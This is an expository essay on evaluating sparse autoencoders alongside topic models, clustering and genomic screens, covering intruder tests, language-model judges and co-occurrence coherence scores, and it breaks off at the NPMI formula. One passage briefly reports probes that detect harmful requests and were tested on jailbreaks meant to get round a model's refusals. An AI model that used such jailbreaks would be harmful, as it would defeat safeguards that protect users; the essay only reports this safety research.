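# How to evaluate exploratory instruments: what topic models, clustering and genomic screens teach about judging sparse autoencoders

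## What exploratory instruments produce and why they are hard to judge

An exploratory instrument is a method that searches data without a preset question and returns a list of candidates for people to examine. Topic models do this for collections of text, cluster analysis for almost any kind of measurement, and genomic screens for the genes of a cell or the DNA of a population. Since 2023, researchers have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) similarly on the internals of neural networks, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An SAE breaks the numbers passing through a network into thousands of components, and a person or another language model tries to work out what each one represents.

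Such methods are hard to judge because they are meant to find things nobody had listed, so there are no known answers to check their results against. By contrast, engineers can score a spam filter by counting how many already sorted messages it puts in the right folder. Statisticians, text analysts and geneticists have spent decades developing substitutes for known answers. SAE researchers need these substitutes now because they disagree about whether SAEs are any good.

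### Exploration and confirmation

The distinction between exploring data and confirming a claim owes much to the statistician John Tukey. *EDA history*, an account of the movement's origins, records that he opened the first chapter of his 1977 textbook by calling exploratory data analysis "detective work". In a later set of lectures, *Exploratory Data Analysis: Past, Present, and Future*, Tukey (1993) held that an analysis is truly confirmatory only if someone gathered the data after formulating the question clearly. His principles for exploration included a willingness to notice some things that happened by chance alongside things with a continuing existence, and he thought an apparent pattern could deserve attention without being statistically significant. Some false candidates are therefore to be expected, and what matters is how many there are and how easily later work can rule them out.

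Tukey did not rank exploratory or confirmatory analysis above the other. He titled a 1980 article *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory*, and *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science* (2018), an essay in defence of exploration, quotes his view that to try to replace either by the other "is madness". In the 1993 lectures he said that researchers often need to explore old data before they can formulate a question and plan the collection of new data. Even in a clinical trial, where the main analysis is purely confirmatory, he thought it would often be foolish not to run an exploratory analysis as well, for hints about the next experiment.

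Andrew Gelman disputes this division in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025), arguing that graphs and p-values are both ways of checking a model against data. His argument is about techniques and doesn't contradict Tukey's rule about timing. When someone notices a pattern in a dataset, they still need other data to confirm it, whether they found it with a plot or a p-value.

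### Four instruments

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei and colleagues published in 2003, is the classic topic model. The analyst supplies a collection of documents, each reduced to counts of its words, and chooses the number of topics. LDA treats each document as if it had been written by a random procedure, which *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) sets out step by step. For each document, the procedure draws topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over proportions that add up to one. For each word position, it draws one topic according to θ, then draws a word from that topic's own distribution over the vocabulary. To fit the model, an algorithm looks for topics and proportions that make the observed words probable. Each topic is one candidate, and people usually read it as a list of its ten or twenty most probable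 words and supply any name themselves.

Cluster analysis starts from a table of objects and measurements, say patients and their blood values. In k-means the analyst picks a number of clusters k, and the algorithm looks for the grouping that minimises the summed squared distance between each object xᵢ and the mean μ of its cluster:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(cluster of i)‖²

K-means alternates between assigning every object to the nearest mean and recomputing the means, and different starting points can lead to different final groupings. Hierarchical clustering, in its usual bottom-up form, needs only the distances between objects. It starts with each object in its own group, repeatedly merges the two closest groups, and produces a tree, which the analyst cuts at some height to get clusters. The rule for measuring the distance between two groups (nearest members, farthest members, averages) can change the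 tree a good deal. With either method, each cluster is one candidate.

Genomic screens find candidates by measurement rather than optimisation. In an RNA interference screen, short RNA molecules make a cell destroy the messages copied from one gene, which lowers that gene's activity. In a CRISPR knockout screen, a guide RNA steers a cutting enzyme to the gene, and faulty repair of the cut often disables it. A pooled screen targets thousands of genes at once, typically one per cell. After the cells have grown, sometimes in the presence of a drug, sequencing shows which guides have become rarer or more common, and so which genes affect survival. A genome-wide association study alters no genes and instead tests hundreds of thousands or millions of DNA variants, one at a time, for a statistical link with a trait across many people. Its candidates are at first only stretches of DNA rather than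 single genes, because people inherit neighbouring variants together. In all these screens, candidates that pass the threshold are called hits.

The raw material of an SAE is a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes at some layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Let x be one such list. An encoder turns x into a second, usually much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z as x̂ = Wz + b. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W is its direction in the network's activation space. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, write the training loss as

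L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Without the penalty, a long enough z could copy x, and its entries wouldn't have to mean anything. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and sets all but the K largest entries to zero. Each latent is one candidate, which people interpret by reading the texts on which it is most active or by having a language model write a description.

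A gene exists independently of the screen, so a second laboratory can test it by other means. Topics, clusters and latents exist only as parts of a fitted model, and another fit may contain nothing that corresponds to them. LDA's likelihood, the k-means distance and the SAE loss also don't reward a candidate for being understandable or useful. A good value shows that the algorithm optimized its objective well, but the result may not serve the analyst's purpose.

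### What labels can and cannot settle

One way to judge the candidates is to compare them with data that people have already labelled. This is a useful check, because a tool that misses everything already known is suspect, but labels cover only what somebody thought to name. Suppose an archive has sorted its newspaper stories by section. If a topic model reproduced the sections perfectly, the archive would learn nothing new. If the model instead grouped stories about layoffs from the business, sports and culture pages, a historian of work might consider that topic the best in the output. Scored against the sections, however, it would count as a mistake and get no more credit than a topic made of typesetting debris.

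A labelled task also allows comparison with methods that could not do the exploratory job at all. A classifier trained on the labels optimises exactly what the test measures, so it should beat a method that never saw them. Tukey wrote in 1962 that an approximate answer to the right question is far better than an exact answer to the wrong one (*Quotations John Tukey*). Accuracy on labels gives a very exact answer, but whether it answers the right question depends on what the tool is for. The argument over SAEs has centred on this since 2025.

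### Sparse autoencoders on known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued that since nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, SAEs can't be checked against them directly and should at least improve performance on some real task. They tested SAEs on probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a headline ran on the front page. Five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the raw activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

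The comparison tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's existing methods improves results. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data, with and without SAE probes among the options. With plentiful, balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. They had expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents might protect a classifier from overfitting. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, skewed the classes and flipped up to half the labels, but found no average gain. On eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts, such as being in another language, plain logistic regression generalised better than SAE probes.

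In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering. Steering means altering a model's activations so that its output takes up a given concept. They drew 500 concepts from existing machine-written descriptions of SAE latents and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines a language model's ratings of the output for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the user's instruction. The figures are averages over two Gemma 2 models.

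| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of finetuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, takes the average activations over texts with the concept and subtracts the average over texts without it. It beat the SAE at both detection and steering. However, the bottom two rows show that detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent instead of trusting its description. A large part of the detection failure therefore came from the descriptions, and Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor performance at least partly to the automatic labelling. Choosing better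 latents did not improve steering.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since challenged that last finding. They matched latents to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches after some filtering, and steered with those. Their scores were close to the LoRA reference but below prompting. Because the procedure keeps only concepts for which the SAE has a well-matched latent, it shows that good steering latents exist, but not whether the SAE has one for a concept chosen in advance.

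The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had built the SAEs used in these experiments on Gemma, also reported a negative result in a research update on LessWrong (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team trained probes to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets and on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. Linear probes on all the raw activations were almost perfect even on the new data. Probes using a handful of SAE latents did nearly as well on familiar data but declined more on the new data, although the team had predicted that they would generalise better. Because of this and the other negative studies, the team shifted its effort away from improving SAEs, at least for the short term. It still singled out exploratory debugging of puzzling model behaviour as a promising use for them.

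Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who debated the result with the team, doubted that the experiment tested SAEs at all. He thought it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and argued that they might not, even with an SAE that split activations perfectly into meaningful parts.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues offer a more general reply, which distinguishes methods that take a concept as input from methods that output one. In detection and steering, somebody names a concept and the method then acts on it. In discovery, an analyst asks which properties of a headline predict clicks, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers, without knowing what the answer will look like. An "unknown" concept in this sense can still be a familiar idea. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing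 that it drew readers to certain headlines.

Peng and colleagues also explain why SAEs should do worse than classifiers and prompting when the concept is given. An SAE's rebuilt activations contain less information than the originals, so a classifier that reads the originals has more information to use. Prompting steers well because developers have trained language models to follow instructions. Neither advantage helps anyone find concepts they have not thought of. Peng and colleagues cite hypothesis generation from labelled text, and work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on how a language model rhymes, as cases where SAEs do well. In the rhyming study, a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes ahead, and further experiments supported the idea.

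Their strongest argument is that an SAE's errors matter less when it is used to suggest hypotheses. Once an analyst has put a candidate into words, other people can check it directly against the data, without using the SAE again. A latent that fires on only half the relevant headlines would miss half the cases if used as a detector, but it may still lead to a true hypothesis about headlines.

Peng and colleagues concede that SAEs are improving on known concepts, which makes the pattern less clear, and that some researchers will regard steering and similar tasks as the ones that matter. Marks attributed only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. A more serious problem is that simple baselines can also be used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found SAEs promising for spotting misleading regularities and bad labels in datasets,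 but then got similar results without them. The Google DeepMind team used SAEs to notice that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, but thought it could plausibly have found this another way, given more time. Marks reported that plain semantic search had done well in an exercise where investigators looked for a hidden flaw in a model. The distinction between inputs and outputs explains why a discovery tool can be useful even if it loses at detection, but showing that SAEs are good at discovery requires comparing them with other methods that also start without the concept.

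### The sparse autoencoder as a topic model

One participant in the same LessWrong discussion suggested grouping SAEs with unsupervised methods such as clustering, and no longer expecting them to reveal the "true" units of a network's computation. Marks was happy to treat SAEs as a tool for "fancy clustering" with some connection to the model's mechanisms. Girrbach and Akata formalize a similar comparison, between SAEs and topic models.

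This model adapts LDA by representing each document as an embedding D, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for the whole document, instead of as word counts. Each topic k has a direction μₖ in the embedding space instead of a distribution over words. To generate a document, the model draws topic proportions θ as in LDA, then draws the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with mean ρ. For each contribution, it picks a topic according to θ, draws a direction from a Gaussian centered on that topic's μₖ, and multiplies it by a positive strength drawn from a gamma distribution. The embedding is the sum of all contributions plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The expected embedding is a mixture of the topics' directions weighted by θ, just as the expected word counts in LDA are a mixture of the topics' word distributions weighted by θ.

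Three assumptions lead from this model to the SAE loss:

1. Every document consists of a great many tiny contributions. Formally, ρ grows without limit while the shape parameter α₀ of the gamma distribution shrinks to zero, and their product approaches a finite number κ. The total strength of topic k then follows a gamma distribution with shape κθₖ and rate β.
2. The cloud around each topic direction shrinks to a point. All contributions from topic k line up with μₖ, and only their total strength matters.
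3. Given θ, the total strengths of different topics are independent of one another.

Let s be the total strength over all topics, and let W be the matrix whose columns are the directions μₖ. The embedding is then D = sWθ plus noise. Setting a = sθ gives D = Wa plus noise, where no entry of a is negative. This is the decoder of an SAE, and the entries of a are its latents.

What remains is to find the most probable s and θ for an observed embedding. By Bayes' rule this means minimising

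‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σₖ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ

The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise, the two terms in s from the gamma distribution of the total strength, and the sum from the Dirichlet distribution of the proportions, whose parameters are the αₖ. Setting κ and every αₖ to 1 removes both logarithms. Since the proportions add up to one, s is equal to the sum of the entries of a, which leaves

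‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β‖a‖₁

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss, with λ = 2σ²β. The sparsity penalty, which designers normally justify by its results, corresponds here to a prior belief that documents carry little topical content in total. That belief gets more weight when the embeddings are noisier. The encoder estimates a in one pass instead of solving the minimisation separately for each document. For TopK SAEs, Girrbach and Akata replace the first assumption with a hard limit on the number of active topics.

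The derivation uses θ for the topic weights actually realised in a document, on the assumption that κ is large, but it yields the familiar loss only at κ = 1. The match holds for the simplified model D = sWθ plus noise, and less closely for the original model. The independence assumption also excludes newer SAEs that arrange their latents in a hierarchy.

Girrbach and Akata conclude that a latent is a theme that combines with other themes to account for an embedding, and that nobody should expect to control a model with it. This view fits the steering scores in AxBench better than it fits the later ones from Jørgensen and Hansen. SAEs and topic models still differ in scale and format. An SAE has thousands of latents, while a topic model commonly has a few dozen or a few hundred topics, and a latent comes without a word list. Girrbach and Akata had to learn a word distribution for each latent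 and merge similar latents before they could compare the two. The resulting topics were more coherent than those of eight neural topic models on text. They also worked with embeddings of whole documents and images, whereas interpretability researchers mostly train SAEs on activations at single tokens, where it is less clear what a mixture of themes would be.

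## Asking people: the intruder test

Analysts usually judge a topic by reading its most probable words and deciding whether they make sense. This check is weak because people can find a theme in almost any list, particularly one from their own model. The intruder test instead uses a question with a right answer. An experimenter adds one foreign item to a candidate's own items, and a judge who doesn't know which one it is has to find it. If the candidate's items share a pattern that the judge can recognise, the foreign item stands out. Otherwise the judge has to guess, which succeeds at a known rate.

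### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

Chang and colleagues (2009) devised the intruder test for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves*. Researchers at the time compared topic models mostly by how well they predicted unseen documents, and printed a few good topics as evidence that the topics were meaningful. Chang and colleagues wanted to measure whether a topic's words belong together and whether a model assigns topics to documents as a person would.

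In word intrusion, the experimenter picks a topic at random, takes its five most probable words and adds an intruder. The intruder must have a low probability in this topic, so that it is unlikely to fit by accident, and a high probability in some other topic, so that judges don't reject it just for being rare. The judge sees the six words in random order and chooses the one that doesn't belong. In the set {dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow} most people choose "apple". In {car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire} the words have no clear connection, so people choose more or less at random.

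The score for topic k is its model precision, the share of judges who find the intruder:

MPₖ = (1/S) Σₛ 1(iₖₛ = ωₖ)

Here S is the number of judges, iₖₛ is the word that judge s chose, ωₖ is the true intruder, and 1(·) is one when iₖₛ and ωₖ match and zero otherwise. Guessing gives an average of 1/6, or about 0.17. A topic can score below that if judges find one of its own words more out of place than the intruder. One topic from the *New York Times* contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight judges picked "taxis".

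Topic intrusion tests the link between topics and documents. The judge reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each as a list of its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the highest proportions in that document according to the model, and the experimenter draws the fourth at random from those with low proportions. The judge picks the topic that doesn't belong. Some wrong answers are worse than others here, so Chang and colleagues scored each document d by its topic log odds:

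TLO(d) = (1/S) Σₛ [log θ(d, j*) − log θ(d, jₛ)]

θ(d, j) is the proportion of topic j in the document, j* is the true intruder and jₛ is the topic that judge s chose. A correct answer contributes zero, which is also the highest possible average. Suppose the intruder has a proportion of 0.01 and a judge instead rejects a topic with a proportion of 0.20. That answer contributes log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0. If two of eight judges make this mistake and the rest are right, the document scores about −0.75. An article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored high, while the encyclopedia article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, was near the bottom.

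### Predictive fit and interpretability

Chang and colleagues compared LDA with two related models. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), which is older, treats each document's topic proportions as free parameters. The correlated topic model extends LDA by allowing some topics to occur together more often than others. The team fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They first removed proper nouns, which had required too much encyclopedic knowledge from judges in early trials. Eight workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, did each task.

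To measure predictive fit, Chang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the documents and calculated the held-out likelihood, the probability the fitted model gives to their words. They also ranked the vocabulary by predicted probability and recorded the average rank of the words that appeared. The correlated topic model had the best likelihood in three of the six combinations of corpus and topic number, and the best average rank in five. But its topics did worst with the judges. LDA usually had the highest model precision, and both LDA and pLSI generally beat the correlated topic model on topic log odds. Precision tended to fall as likelihood rose, which Chang and colleagues took as a sign that the finer topics of larger models are less useful to people.

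The test itself may explain part of the correlated topic model's poor results. Chang and colleagues point out that when topics are correlated, the intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one being tested. A judge could then miss the intruder even though the topic is coherent.

Later work also shows that good prediction and interpretable topics need not conflict. In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) fitted five topic models to 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators. They made one model deliberately bad by stopping it after a single iteration, and gave another 500 topics so that it would overfit. Because judges often found the original tasks too hard, the researchers added an easier one, in which judges see four sets of four words and pick the set that comes from a different topic than the other three. This task ranked the five models in the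 same order as held-out likelihood did. The model with 100 topics came first, with judges finding the odd set nearly 85 percent of the time. The ranking from the original word intrusion task did not match the likelihood ranking, but the unfinished model scored worst on every task. Repeating a batch of 500 questions gave nearly the same scores.

### Word vectors

A word vector represents a word as a list of numbers, which an algorithm learns from the contexts where the word appears. Each position in the list is a dimension, and we can rank words by their values on one dimension, much as we rank them by their probability in a topic. In standard vectors, the top-ranked words rarely make sense as a group. For example, "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational" are near the top of one dimension of GloVe, a widely used set of vectors.

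Researchers building word vectors with meaningful dimensions adopted word intrusion to check whether they had succeeded. *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) used it to test vectors made by factorising a table of word co-occurrences so that few entries are non-zero and none are negative. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) later used questions such as "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where "identity" is the intruder. Agreement between the three judges rose from 57 percent on ordinary vectors to 71 percent on sparse ones. Agreement is useful alongside accuracy because judges who are all guessing seldom choose the same word.

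*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) came closest to today's SAEs. It trained a sparse autoencoder on existing 300-dimensional word vectors to produce sparse vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Each question showed a dimension's top four words and an intruder, which was a word from the bottom half of that dimension's ranking that also ranked in the top tenth of another dimension. For each set of vectors, the study tested 300 dimensions, gave each question to three workers and took the majority answer. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

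| Vectors | Starting from GloVe | Starting from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 26% |
| Sparse vectors by Faruqui and colleagues' method | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | 68% | 75% |

The gap between SPINE and the original vectors is too large to be explained by details of the procedure. The comparison with the other sparse method is less fair, because Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE's settings with an automatic coherence score but ran the competing method with its recommended settings. They also stress that the original vectors are informative despite their low scores on the intruder test. GloVe and word2vec place words with similar meanings close together, but this structure doesn't line up with single dimensions.

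By 2024 the test was standard in this field. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes word intrusion as the de facto evaluation of interpretability. The paper compares SPINE with a newer method and finds them about equal.

### Latents in a language model

The intruder test is especially appealing for SAEs because it requires no written description of a latent. Any score that relies on a description, as in Wu and colleagues' detection test, depends on both the quality of the latent and the skill of whoever described it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, count a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp its meaning and so tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if they can't put that meaning into a sentence.

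They trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. Each question has five 32-token passages. Four activate the latent being tested, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. They used passages instead of single words because many latents are active on several tokens in a row. They highlighted the tokens on which the latent is active in the four genuine passages, and about the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. All four genuine passages come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so they can compare results for strong and weak activations.

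Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges themselves. Over 56 latents, they found the intruder 65 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. Their accuracy was above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on about one in seven. It averaged 78 percent when the passages came from the strongest activations. With weaker activations it was lower but still well above chance, and it stayed above 75 percent for the best latents. The test is more demanding than looking at a latent's strongest examples, which is what people usually see when they browse an SAE. But Paulo and Belrose designed the test and know SAEs well, so they are not typical judges, and 56 latents from one very small model are a modest sample.

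A variation of the test checks whether a latent has the same meaning at every strength. All five passages activate the latent, but one does so at a different strength from the other four. If latents simply switched on for one concept, a judge should do no better than chance, or 20 percent. The language model Llama 3.1 70B, acting as judge, found a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51 percent of the time. It found a strong example among weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, worse than chance, perhaps because the weak examples differ so much from one another that one of them looks like the intruder. Paulo and Belrose could rule out the idea that most latents stand for a single concept that is either present or absent, so a description based on the strongest examples may not fit the rest.

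### Language models as judges

An SAE has far more latents than people can test by hand, so Paulo and Belrose gave the same questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two human judges correlated with each other at 0.87, and the model correlated with them at 0.86 and 0.69. The model was less accurate than the people on most latents, so its scores are better for ranking latents than for estimating human accuracy. Its lower accuracy also suggests that it wasn't detecting patterns too convoluted for humans to see. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, averaged only 27 percent accuracy, so the choice of judge matters.

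*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), the most detailed study of such a judge, applied the test to Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids, called residues. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find which of five stretches of 33 residues did not belong. It received the stretches with the latent's active positions marked, along with the protein's name and nearby entries from a database of known protein features.

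Each latent went through 24 to 54 trials, with a median of 42. How many correct answers are enough to rule out guessing? A judge who guesses is right with probability 0.2 on each trial, so the chance of at least c correct answers out of n follows from the binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ c) = Σₓ₌c…n C(n, x) · 0.2ˣ · 0.8ⁿ⁻ˣ

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n answers are correct. For a latent with 42 trials, guessing gives 8.4 correct answers on average. The chance of guessing 13 or more correctly is 0.062, and the chance of guessing 14 or more correctly is 0.030. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a latent needs only 14 correct answers to pass, an accuracy of 33 percent.

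Jedryszek and Crook preferred a threshold of 50 percent accuracy, or 21 correct answers out of 42, which guessing would produce only about 1.4 times in 100,000. Of the 141 latents they tested, 61 passed the binomial threshold (p < 0.05) and 17 passed the stricter one, so the choice of threshold alone changes the share of "interpretable" latents from 43 to 12 percent. The looser threshold would also need a correction for testing many latents, because up to seven or so of the 141 could pass it by luck even if every latent were meaningless.

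The study also shows how a faulty setup can make good latents look bad. In an early version, the judge could write at most 16 tokens per answer, and every latent scored close to chance. Jedryszek and Crook became suspicious and tested 20 latents known to respond to a single amino acid. These also scored close to chance, at 17 percent. When the limit was raised to 512 tokens, the judge scored 97 percent on them, while questions made of five unrelated stretches stayed at chance. Without these known latents, they could easily have concluded that the SAE had learned nothing a judge could recognise.

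The opposite error is to leave a cue that reveals the intruder even when there is no pattern to find. A genuine stretch is centred on a peak of the latent's activity, so its middle residue is marked. If the experimenter marks random positions in the intruder, a simple rule that looks only at the position of the marks finds it 80 percent of the time. Jedryszek and Crook avoided this by copying the marks from another genuine stretch, and a rule of this kind then found the intruder 20 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose highlighted random tokens in their intruders, which may have made some of their questions too easy.

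Even with these problems fixed, it was unclear what the language model judge was recognising. A rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted got 36 percent of all trials right, slightly more than the judge's 34 percent, and it passed 16 of the 17 latents that the judge had passed. On 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the genuine stretches, the judge scored 15 percent, no better than guessing. The prompt had instructed it to start with the identity of the amino acids, which probably increased its reliance on them. A shared amino acid is a real pattern, but biologists want to know about function and structure. To test for those, the intruders need to match the genuine stretches on the highlighted amino acid.

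### Recognition and discovery

A high score shows that a judge can recognise what a candidate's items have in common. This matters because people can't turn a candidate into a hypothesis if they see no pattern in it. But familiar concepts are easier to recognise, and one that is new to the judges may look like noise until someone works out what it is. The latents that respond to one amino acid pass most easily and are the least informative, since anyone can find that amino acid by reading the sequence. A latent that scored 42 percent, below the stricter threshold, turned out to be disproportionately active at sites where proteins bind zinc.

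The test also doesn't measure whether a latent is important or redundant, because each one is judged separately. A latent for semicolons and a latent for deception would score the same, and a hundred near-copies of one latent would all pass. Subramanian and colleagues found that SPINE's dimensions became more interpretable when there were 2,000 or more of them, but the vectors performed much worse in practical tasks. In the extreme case, every word would have its own dimension, so each dimension would be perfectly clear but the vectors would no longer record that any two words are related.

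An intruder test also cannot show that the network uses a latent. The judge sees only inputs on which the latent is active, and a latent can track something in the input that has no effect on the output. Jedryszek and Crook therefore leave open whether Boltz-1 relies on zinc binding, and say that only an intervention on the model could settle it.

### From coherence to labels and documents

An analyst can give a coherent candidate the wrong name. Ying and colleagues describe a topic in the senators' posts whose top words include "health", "care", "access" and "affordable". The topic could be about healthcare or reproductive rights, and the finding that women in Congress discuss it more would mean something different in each case. Political scientists often use topics to measure such concepts, but word lists are usually the main evidence they publish. Of 20 articles with topic models in three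 leading political science journals from 2018 to early 2021, 19 showed word lists, and more than half reported no other validation.

Ying and colleagues therefore adapted the test to labels. In label intrusion, a judge reads a post and four labels, three for the post's most prominent topics and one for another topic, and picks the one that doesn't fit. In the optimal label task, the judge picks the best of four labels for the post. To check whether the tasks could distinguish good labels from mediocre ones, they wrote one set of labels after reading 50 posts per topic and had research assistants write another from the word lists alone. All the posts were about domestic policy, and the wrong labels came either from other domestic topics or from foreign and military affairs. A judge who guessed at random would be right 25 percent of the time.

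| Labels | Intrusion, domestic intruder | Intrusion, foreign or military intruder | Optimal label, all domestic | Optimal label, wrong ones all foreign or military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written after reading posts | 70% | 93% | 79% | 96% |
| Written from word lists | 49% | 94% | 72% | 92% |

With unrelated alternatives, both sets of labels looked excellent. Careful reading made a clear difference only when the alternatives were similar. As in the protein study, how much a pass means depends on how closely the wrong answers resemble the right one. An SAE label such as "medical text" might do well against latents for sport and programming but fail against one for veterinary medicine. Ying and colleagues warn against any fixed pass mark for this reason. They see their tasks as a supplement to checks designed for each study, such as whether senators talk more about the subjects of the committees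 they chair.

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) replaces the intruder test with a task that imitates what researchers do with a topic. A judge reads 15 keywords and seven documents from the topic and writes a label. The judge then sees seven other documents, chosen to cover the range of the model's scores for that topic. The judge rates how well each fits the label from 1 to 5, then ranks them. The topic does well if the judge's ranking agrees with the model's. This tests weak matches as well as strong ones, and a topic with clear keywords can still fail if the model assigns it to the wrong documents.

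Hoyle and colleagues used 50-topic models of Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills, sampled eight topics from each model, and had at least four judges evaluate each topic. LDA did at least as well as a neural topic model and BERTopic, which clusters documents by their embeddings. For several BERTopic topics, the model even tended to rank documents in the opposite order from the judges. Topics on which judges disagreed with one another tended to be too broad or to mix several themes, but when judges agreed with one another and not with the model, the model had more likely assigned documents poorly.

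Hoyle and colleagues also tested language models in place of a human judge. Earlier attempts to automate word intrusion, by Stammbach and colleagues in 2023 and Rahimi and colleagues in 2024, had mixed success, and in some cases standard automatic coherence scores matched human judgement better. On the new task, most of the larger models matched the other judges' ratings of single documents about as well as a randomly chosen person did. They were less reliable at ranking whole topics. Their rankings mostly correlated with the human ranking at below 0.5, though a single person's ranking agreed with the other judges' no better. Replacing a whole panel with one model would also hide disagreement between people, which Hoyle and colleagues regard as a strong sign of a bad topic.

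## Automatic scores in place of human judgement

Tests with human judges are slow, and a topic model's developer may want to compare hundreds of versions. Researchers therefore looked for a score that a computer could calculate from a topic's words and that would agree with people's judgements of the topic. Machine translation already had automatic scores that correlated with human ratings, which had made large-scale comparisons possible. The most successful scores for topic models rest on the assumption that words that seem to belong together also tend to appear near each other in text.

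### Scoring a topic by word co-occurrence

In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (2010), Newman, Lau and colleagues tested this assumption. They fitted LDA to 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books, and nine people rated 237 of the topics from 1 (useless) to 3 (useful). A topic counted as useful if a person could easily label it and imagine using it to search for documents. All nine gave a 3 to "space, earth, moon, science, scientist, light, nasa, mission, planet, mars" and a 1 to "dog, moment, hand, face, love, self, eye, turn, young, character".

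The team then compared 15 automatic scores with these ratings. The most consistent was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words a and b occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

P(a) is the share of ten-word windows in a reference corpus, here Wikipedia, that contain the word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. A topic's score is the mean or median of the scores for all pairs of its top words (45 pairs for ten words).

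The rank correlation between PMI and the human ratings was 0.74 to 0.78, depending on the collection and on whether the mean or median was used. One rater's scores correlated with those of the other eight at 0.73 to 0.82, so PMI agreed with the group about as well as a person did. Another score, based on the titles of Google search results, correlated better with the ratings than PMI on the news topics (0.80) but much worse on the books (0.51), so a good correlation on one collection did not guarantee a good one on another.

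PMI also has a bias towards rare words. Consider two words that only ever appear together. If they occur in one window in 10,000, their PMI is log 10,000, or about 9.2. If they occur in one window in 100, it is only about 4.6, although the connection is just as close. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, removed most of this bias by adopting normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which Gerlof Bouma had proposed in 2009:

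NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / −log P(a, b)

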